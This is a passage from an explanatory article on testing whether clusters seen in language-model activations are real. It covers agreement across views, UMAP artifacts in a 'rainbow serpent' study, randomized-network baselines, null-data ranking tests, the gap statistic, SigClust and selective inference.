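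*Consensus clustering*, which is popular in cancer genomics, clusters many random subsamples and records how often each pair of points ends up in the same group. A heat map of these frequencies shows sharp blocks when the groups are stable. But a uniformly filled square can also produce four sharp blocks, because its corners fix where the boundaries fall. John, Watson and colleagues (2020), in *M3C*, report that the widely used version of the method is biased toward larger numbers of clusters and gives many false positives. Their replacement compares the result with simulated reference data.

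### How fast agreement reduces the risk

Suppose a false cluster has a chance *q* of appearing in any one view, independently of whether it appears in the others. The chance that it appears in all *k* views is *q* to the power *k*. If *q* is 5%, this is 1 in 400 for two views and 1 in 8,000 for three.

Now suppose there is also a chance *c* that a shared cause, such as a badly chosen set of prompts, puts the false cluster into every view. The chance that all views show it becomes

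c + (1 − c) · q^k

The table compares the two cases for *q* = 5%:

| Views | All wrong, no shared cause | All wrong, shared cause with a chance of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 2.01% |
| 10 | About 1 in 10 trillion | 2.00% |

When the views share a cause of error, the second view removes most of the risk that more views can remove, and the third removes most of the rest. If each view is less reliable, more views are needed. If *q* is 50%, it takes six views for the independent part of the risk to fall below 2%. After that, the risk won't fall much further unless we change whatever the views share.

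The floor also means that agreement can multiply the odds that a cluster is real by at most 1/*c*, which is 50 here, even if real clusters appear in every view. If only one in ten apparent clusters is real, perfect agreement raises the probability from 10% to about 85%, however many views there are.

These calculations assume the cluster must appear in every view. If a researcher makes many views and shows only the best one, extra views increase the risk of showing a false cluster. With 20 independent views and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false cluster is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, each view would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26%. The interviews by Jeon and colleagues suggest that such selection is common.

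If the 20 views are nearly identical, the chance of a false cluster in the best one is much closer to 5%, because a false cluster in one view usually appears in the others too. For the same reason, their agreement adds almost no evidence that a cluster is real.

### What two views have in common

No one has measured *q* and *c* for plots of activations, but it is possible to rank changes of view by how much the old and new views share. The table starts with the smallest change:

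| What changes | What stays the same | An error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Everything else, including the nearest neighbors | Breaks that depend on starting positions, as in t-SNE pictures of a square grid |
| Settings | Method, preprocessing, inputs, model | Noise clumps at a low perplexity |
| Method | Preprocessing, inputs, model | Gaps that t-SNE invents or exaggerates |
| Preprocessing | Inputs, model | Groups that come from a few large coordinates |
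| Inputs | Model | Groups that reflect the source of the texts, as with neuron 221 in BERT |
| Retrained model | Architecture, training data, often the inputs | Accidents of one training run |

The order is only a rough guide, because some changes of method are larger than others. t-SNE and UMAP both start from nearest neighbors, so they can produce the same error for the same points, while PCA is more likely to fail in a different way.

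Retraining the model and changing the prompts catch different errors. If a researcher gives a retrained model the same badly chosen prompts, the cluster they caused will probably reappear. Testing the original model with new prompts can't show whether another model would have learned the same grouping. A group missing from the retrained model may still be real in the original, so retraining matters most for claims about language models in general.

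### Published numbers of views

Some researchers have published how many views they used, but none of these numbers is a rule for when to believe a cluster. Nylund and colleagues chose between 10 and 1,000 runs, depending on the size of the data. Hasan and colleagues chose ten altered data sets per condition as a compromise between stable estimates and computing time, and deliberately set no threshold for how much change is acceptable. More runs would measure the effect of seeds or noise more precisely, but they wouldn't reveal an error from another source.

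Lehmann and Theisel (2016), in *Optimal Sets of Projections of High-Dimensional Data*, asked how many linear projections it takes to show everything that any linear projection could show. Like Pires and Branco, they ignore shifting, rotating, stretching and slanting when they compare two projections. Their algorithm starts with one projection and repeatedly adds the one that differs most from what the earlier ones can reproduce. It stops when no projection adds anything.

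The set never needs more than about *d*/2 pictures for *d* coordinates, because each picture covers two directions. Seven pictures were enough for a table of wines with 14 columns, while PCA gives 91 pairs of components. This comparison slightly overstates the new method's advantage, because the 91 pairs reuse the same 14 components, and seven pairs without repeats would also cover them all. In the five test tables, which had 5 to 33 columns, only the first two to four pictures showed relevant patterns.

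A viewer can still miss a group in a complete set of plots. Suppose two groups each have a standard deviation of 1 in each of 100 coordinates, and their centers are 6 units apart, with the gap spread evenly over the coordinates. Fifty plots of two coordinates each would form a complete set, but the centers would be only 0.85 units apart in each plot, too close to appear as two groups. Lehmann and Theisel's algorithm would probably find this gap, because it favors directions with large variance, but it could miss a gap along a direction with little variance.

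A complete set of pictures doesn't protect against false groups either. Activations from 500 prompts vary along at most 499 directions, so 250 two-dimensional pictures would cover them all. But as the colon cancer example showed, some combination of those directions separates the prompts perfectly no matter how they are labeled. A minimal set of projections helps researchers avoid looking at the same thing twice, but they still have to test any groups they find.

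### A serpent made of tokens

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) inferred a good deal of structure from UMAP plots and ran more checks than most researchers do. They used UMAP to study how the internal organization of a small language model develops during training, much as biologists use it to follow cells in an embryo. The model has 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads, the separate units that make up its attention components.

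Each of their points represents a token in its context by 16 numbers called *susceptibilities*, one per head, rather than by activations. To compute each number, they varied that head's weights slightly and measured how the model's error on the token changed along with its overall error. A negative number means the head helps predict the token, and a positive number means the head hinders the prediction.

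They computed these numbers for 260,000 tokens from 13 collections of text, standardized them and ran UMAP, which produced a long, thin shape they call the "rainbow serpent". Different kinds of token lie in different stripes. One stripe contains *induction* tokens, which complete a pair of tokens that appeared earlier in the text. A "spacing fin" sticks out from the body and contains spaces and line breaks that follow other spaces. Nobody had described this structure before, so the team needed to show that it wasn't an artifact of UMAP.

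Their checks cover four of the six changes in the ranking:

| Change | What they did |
|---|---|
| Settings | Varied the number of neighbors from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, and the minimum distance between plotted points from 0 to 0.5 |
| Method | Compared the picture with PCA |
| Inputs | Repeated the PCA on ten separate draws of tokens from each collection |
| Retrained model | Trained three more models with different starting weights and a different order of training text |

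The team dismissed any pattern that didn't appear at every number of neighbors they tried. This rule is much stricter than choosing the best setting, and it protects well against clumps caused by noise.

PCA confirmed the overall shape. The first component runs along the serpent's length and accounts for 95% of the variance, which explains why the serpent is so long and thin. The second component separates induction tokens from the others. In the middle of training, when the model learned to complete such pairs, this component's share of the variance among induction tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%, so the serpent's thickening at that stage is in the data.

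But the fin did not appear in a plot of the first three components. Wang and colleagues conclude that it depends on the fourth or later components, each of which holds about 0.3% of the variance or less. UMAP can make such a small difference prominent because it uses only each token's close neighbors. With 260,000 tokens, many have nearly the same position along the first component, so the smaller components determine which of them are neighbors.

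The best evidence for the fin comes from the 16 original numbers, which don't depend on UMAP. The team averaged them over spacing tokens preceded by at least a given number of spaces, and the averages changed as that minimum rose. This suggests that the model treats a space differently depending on how many spaces precede it. But that would make the fin a gradual progression rather than a separate cluster, and at the end of training it is attached to the body.

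At an earlier stage, a group of spacing tokens had broken away from the body completely. The gap remained when the team raised the number of neighbors from 45 to 125. Only one of the three retrained models showed a similar break, though all four models ended up with a fin. The break may be real in the models that have it, but not every such model goes through it. To judge how wide the gap is, the team would have to measure it in the 16 original numbers.

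The four models share a possible cause of the fin: their tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, often turns single spaces into tokens of their own. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the fin more prominent. Testing this requires a different tokenizer, and even one model trained with it could be enough.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, relies less on pictures. The team computed susceptibilities for the larger model Pythia-14M and used an algorithm to find clusters. The algorithm found 510 clusters that the team could interpret, such as grammatical patterns, code and mathematical notation, and half of them matched features from sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders learn from activations, while susceptibilities come from varying the weights, so the two methods are less likely to make the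 same mistake than two runs of UMAP. The strength of this evidence depends on how many clusters would match by chance.

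## A randomly initialized BERT: comparing a cluster with what chance produces

A researcher can find out what chance produces by running the same analysis on something that lacks the structure in question. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analyzed the scans with a method common at the time. Parts of its brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs.

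*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar exercise in which the team ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through a BERT with random weights and averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens. Some principal components correlated with whether the review was positive or negative, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Linear probes also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than guessing.

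Most of the correlations are due to chance. If the team had tested 50 components in each of 12 layers, about 30 of the 600 correlations would have passed the 0.05 threshold by chance. The standard correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here would give about 0.00008. The team deliberately didn't apply it and doesn't expect the correlations to pass the stricter threshold.

The probes probably succeed for a different reason. BERT begins by looking up a vector for each token, and even random vectors differ from word to word, so a sentence's average still contains some information about its words. A probe can learn that "awful" tends to appear in bad reviews, and so predict sentiment from the activations even though the model was never trained.

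### Trained and randomized networks in the same test

The proposed test puts the trained network and *m* randomized ones through the same analysis and gives each a score, such as the accuracy of a probe. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (m + 1)

The team tried this with 100 randomized networks on three tasks. On 1,000 review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than its randomized counterparts. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Each probe had 768 coordinates and only 900 training sentences, so a larger sample might have revealed a difference, and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers.

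When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than random ones. The other layers still contain that information, but much of it comes directly from which token is present.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. This time the team randomized the layers but kept the learned token vectors, which by themselves explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing those vectors through the random layers lowered the figure to about 38%. The last layers of the trained model explained clearly more than 38%, so they preserve or add location information that random layers lose.

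The choice of what to randomize determines which question the test answers. These are the main options that the team lists, with the question that each one suits:

| Randomization | What stays intact | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | Architecture and inputs | Did training produce the structure? |
| All layers, but not the token vectors | Learned token vectors | Do the layers add anything to the token vectors? |
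| One block | The rest of the network | Does the structure depend on this block? |
| Partly trained network | Architecture and some of the learning | Does the structure need the rest of the training? |
| Random rotation of the activations | All distances and angles | Do individual coordinates matter? |
| Shuffled labels | The activations | Do the labels match the activations better than chance? |

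Rotating the data or shuffling the labels can't test whether a cluster exists. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so each rotated data set has the same silhouette score as the original and the p-value is 1. Shuffling the labels doesn't move the points. Rotation can test claims about single neurons, though. Bolukbasi and colleagues made nearly this comparison when they found that random directions in BERT produced patterns as often as neurons did.

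### Interpretable features from random transformers

Random networks can also produce features that are easy to name. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on activations from trained and randomized Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model explain each feature from texts that activated it, then tested whether the explanation helped the model recognize the tokens that activate the feature. In many settings, features from the randomized models scored about as well as features from the trained ones.

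The scores fell close to chance only in a control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, so the same word no longer had a consistent representation. The high scores in random networks therefore depend on regularities in the text.

Such structure can survive random weights. Suppose an input is a sum of a few active features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions and most entries of z are 0. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same active features in new directions. If the inputs form groups along one feature's direction, the outputs can form the same groups along its new direction. Heap and colleagues also found signs that a random network with a nonlinear step can make its inputs look sparser than they were, but they did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

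Heap and colleagues did separate trained from randomized networks with a better-chosen measure: how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks, this spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In randomized networks, features at every depth mostly responded to one or a few tokens. So a random baseline can show that a particular score is uninformative without showing that the trained network learned nothing.

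The kind of randomization affected the results too. Networks given new random weights with the same average size and spread as the trained weights resembled the trained network more than Pythia did at its actual starting weights. A researcher who used only the starting weights might have credited training with differences that came from the size of the weights.

### Ranking the real data among null data

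A randomized network helps determine whether training produced a group. To determine whether the activations contain a group at all, a researcher needs *null data*, which are points built to lack clusters but to resemble the activations in other ways. The test has five steps:

1. Choose a statistic that uses all *d* coordinates. One option is the *cluster index*: divide the points into two groups with k-means, then divide the variation within the groups by the total variation. Lower values mean stronger clusters.
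2. Generate a null data set with the same number of points, drawn from a single normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the activations.
3. Run the whole analysis on the null data, including every choice that depended on the real data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are *m* null sets.
5. Rank the real result among the null results and compute the p-value with the formula above, counting null sets whose clusters are at least as strong.

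Null sets with the same covariance as the activations are stretched in the same directions, so a long, thin cloud of points doesn't count as two clusters merely because it is long. Repeating the whole analysis on each null set is just as important. If the researcher looked at ten layers and kept the one with the clearest groups, each null set also needs ten layers, and the researcher must keep the clearest of those.

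Suppose the real activations have a cluster index of 0.70, and 7 of 999 null sets have an index of 0.70 or lower. The p-value is then 8/1,000, or 0.008.

If the real data were another draw from the null distribution, then with *m* null sets they would be equally likely to land in any of the *m* + 1 places in the ranking. The chance of first place is 1/(*m* + 1), which is also the smallest possible p-value, so a researcher needs at least 19 null sets to reach 0.05 and 999 to reach 0.001. With only 19, the real result has to rank above all of them to reach 0.05, whereas with 99, up to four can rank higher and the p-value is still at most 0.05, so the result depends less on a single lucky null set. Someone who tests ten apparent clusters and wants an overall error rate of 5% needs a threshold of 0.005 for each, and at least 199 null sets.

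If the null data are a fair model of activations without clusters, a test based on these counts gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time at the 0.05 threshold. Agreement among 19 UMAP pictures of the same activations has no such known limit on false alarms, because the pictures can share a cause of error. Nylund and colleagues, for example, saw the same false dense areas in 1,000 pictures of one normal sample. If they had instead plotted 19 new samples from the same distribution, the new pictures would probably have had dense areas in other places, and the original sample would not have stood out.

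The same arithmetic applies to judgments by eye. A researcher can hide the real plot among 19 plots of null data and ask a colleague who hasn't seen any of them to pick the one with the clearest groups. A colleague who can't tell the difference will pick the real plot one time in 20.

### How many groups: the gap statistic

K-means can always reduce the variation within groups by making more of them, so a smaller value doesn't by itself justify another group. Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed comparing the reduction with the one expected in data without clusters. For *k* groups, their *gap statistic* is

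Gap(k) = average of log W_k over null sets − log W_k for the real data

where W_k is the variation within the groups. In a common version, the null points fill a box around the data evenly.

The two clusters on a line from the previous section, spread evenly from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, show how it works. With many points, the average squared distances from a point to the center of its group are:

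| Groups | Real data | Points spread evenly from 0 to 16 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.33 | 21.33 | −0.56 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 5.33 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 2.37 | 1.05 |

Going from two groups to three reduces the variation in the real data, but by less than it would in evenly spread points, so the gap falls and the method selects two groups. A slight imbalance between the clusters barely changes these numbers, although it was enough to make the wrong answer, three groups, stable. For evenly spread points, the gap stays near 0 for every *k*, which gives no reason to split them.

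### SigClust and the cost of a wrong null

SigClust, a method from 2008, uses the cluster index and the normal null data described above. It was designed for genomic tables with many more coordinates than points, which make the covariance hard to estimate. Because the cluster index doesn't change when the data are shifted or rotated, the method needs only the variance along each principal component. With 4,096 coordinates, it estimates 4,096 variances instead of about 8.4 million covariance entries.

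Even a significance test can report false clusters. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, tested the original SigClust method on 100 simulated data sets. Each had 100 points drawn from a single normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions, so none contained real clusters. One coordinate had a variance of 1,000 and all others had a variance of 1. SigClust reported significant clusters in all 100 data sets.

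They also derived a formula that explains the error. For a large sample from a normal distribution, the cluster index is

1 − (2/π) · (largest variance / total variance)

In the simulated data, the direction with the largest variance accounts for about half of the total variance, which gives an index of 0.68. The 100 points vary along at most 99 directions, and those directions already contain the noise from all 1,000 coordinates. The original method filled in the missing directions with noise of variance 1, which counted much of the noise twice. This reduced the largest variance to about 35% of the total in the null data and raised the expected index to about 0.78, so the ordinary data looked clustered by comparison.

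Language model activations typically have a few very large coordinates, so a researcher who tests activations from a few hundred prompts could easily make this mistake. The corrected version by Huang, Liu and colleagues gave one false alarm in 100 in the same test. This is partly because it is conservative, and it can miss weak clusters.

Even with the right covariance, a small p-value only shows that the data don't follow a single normal distribution. SigClust also rejects the null hypothesis for points spread evenly over a disk, which have no gaps. The test could also mislead when activations come from a few passages, because tokens from the same passage resemble one another. Null data with 100,000 independent tokens would then be too smooth, and the test could report clusters that are only passages. The null data would need to have tokens grouped into passages in the same way.

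A grouping can be useful even if its p-value is large. Huang, Liu and colleagues applied the test to known subtypes of breast cancer, using 4,000 genes from 348 patients. The basal subtype was clearly separate from the others, but luminal A and luminal B were not clearly separate from each other. Their p-value was about 1, although doctors treat the distinction as important. The two seem to be ends of one stretched distribution.

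Ranking a result against 1,000 null sets cannot give a p-value below about 0.001, yet Huang, Liu and colleagues used that many and report values under 10⁻¹⁰. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) explains that such values come from fitting a normal curve to the null results and reading the p-value from its tail. These values are useful for comparing clusters that all rank first, but they depend on the curve being accurate far beyond any simulated result.

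Ackerman, Adolfsson and Brownstein (2016), in *An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation*, test whether the histogram of distances between all pairs of points has more than one peak, since clusters tend to produce short distances within groups and long ones between them. This requires neither k-means nor simulated data. They compared two tests for peaks, and on a single normal cluster with a few outliers, the Silverman test wrongly found clusters while the dip test didn't. The dip test is therefore safer for activations, where a first token or a full stop can lie far from everything else.

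But a histogram of distances can miss a subspace cluster. In the earlier example, two groups were 6 units apart in one of 4,096 coordinates. The typical distance between points in different groups is only about 0.2 larger than between points in the same group, while the distances have a standard deviation of about 1, so the histogram has one peak.

### Testing on the data that suggested the cluster

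A common shortcut is to cluster the activations and then run an ordinary test of whether the clusters' averages differ. The averages will differ even if the data contain only one group, as in the earlier example of one gene. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) calls this "double dipping" because the researcher uses the same data to form a hypothesis and to test it. The ranking test avoids the problem by clustering the null data too.

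Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, showed how badly an ordinary significance test can fail when it is run on the same data used to find the clusters. They used an algorithm to divide 600 memory T cells, a single type of immune cell, into three clusters. The test gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of clusters. Biologists regularly run tests of this kind after clustering, and the software package Seurat has a function for it.

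Setting aside half of the data doesn't solve the problem if the researcher uses the clusters found in the first half to group the second half. Suppose the first half of a normal sample leads to a cut at 0, and the researcher groups each new point by the side it falls on. The new groups average about −0.8 and 0.8, and an ordinary test again finds a highly significant difference. Gao and colleagues confirmed in simulations that this kind of data splitting gives far too many false alarms.

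Held-out points are useful if the researcher tests something that the assignment doesn't guarantee. The researcher can check for a gap along the direction found in the first half, as with new prompts along a probe direction, or compare the groups on a property not used in the clustering, such as the language of each prompt. The researcher can also split null data in the same way and rank the real held-out result among the null ones. For activations, the split should keep all tokens from one passage on the same side, or the second half will repeat chance patterns from the first.

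Gao and colleagues instead used *selective inference*, which uses all the data but corrects for how the clusters were found. They consider moving two clusters closer together or farther apart along the line between their averages, and work out the distances at which the algorithm would still have found the same two clusters. They then compare the observed distance only with those distances.

For example, suppose the averages of two clusters in a plane differ by 3 standard errors. If the groups had been fixed in advance, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 1.1% of the time. But if the algorithm would have found these clusters only when the difference was at least 2.8 standard errors, which happens by chance about 2.0% of the time, the p-value is the fraction of those cases in which the difference is 3 or more. That is 0.011/0.020, or about 0.56.

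On the T cells, this method gave p-values of 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70, which correctly suggest no real difference. When Gao and colleagues mixed 200 cells from each of three types, the clusters almost exactly matched the types, and every p-value was below 10⁻²⁷.

The correction can also miss real differences. In measurements of penguins' bills and flippers, three pairs of clusters contained different species but had p-values between 0.07 and 0.71. This happened because the algorithm would have found other clusters if the groups had been slightly closer together. The method also assumes that rows are independent and normally distributed with a known covariance. Gao and colleagues estimated the covariance from 9,303 other T cells, and a researcher studying activations would need many additional prompts to estimate it.

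Their exact calculation covers several common forms of hierarchical clustering. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) extends the approach to all forms by adding randomness to the clustering. It also cites a 2023 version for k-means, the algorithm many studies of activations use.

### Significant groups that mean little

A selective test shows that two clusters have different averages, but not that there is a gap between them. If activations for temperatures lie along a continuous curve, the cold half and the hot half have different averages. The test would correctly detect this difference, but a researcher who concluded from it that there are two kinds of temperature would be wrong.

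A weak cluster can also have a small p-value, because the p-value depends on the number of points as well as on the separation. The two groups that are 6 units apart in one of 4,096 coordinates have a cluster index of about 0.9978, while a normal distribution with the same covariance has one of about 0.9984. With 100,000 independent tokens, this difference would be much larger than the variation among null sets, so the p-value would be as small as the number of null sets allows. Yet the silhouette score is only 0.002. A researcher should therefore report both the p-value and the silhouette score.

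Groups created by an outlier coordinate pass the test even more easily. When one coordinate is 100 for half of the tokens and −100 for the other half, the cluster index is 0.29, compared with 0.55 for matched normal data. These groups are real, but the test can't show whether they reflect a topic or a punctuation mark.

Comparing a cluster with those in a randomly initialized network doesn't confirm that its name is right either. If the random network also separates prompts by punctuation, training isn't needed to explain the groups. But training can make that difference more prominent, so a cluster that is much stronger in the trained network could still have the wrong name.

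A significant cluster may also play no part in the network's computation, so researchers change activations and observe the output. These experiments need a baseline too, because even some causal methods have produced plausible explanations of random networks, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. If moving an activation from one cluster to another changes the network's answer, that change is much more informative when moves of the same length in random directions leave the answer the same.
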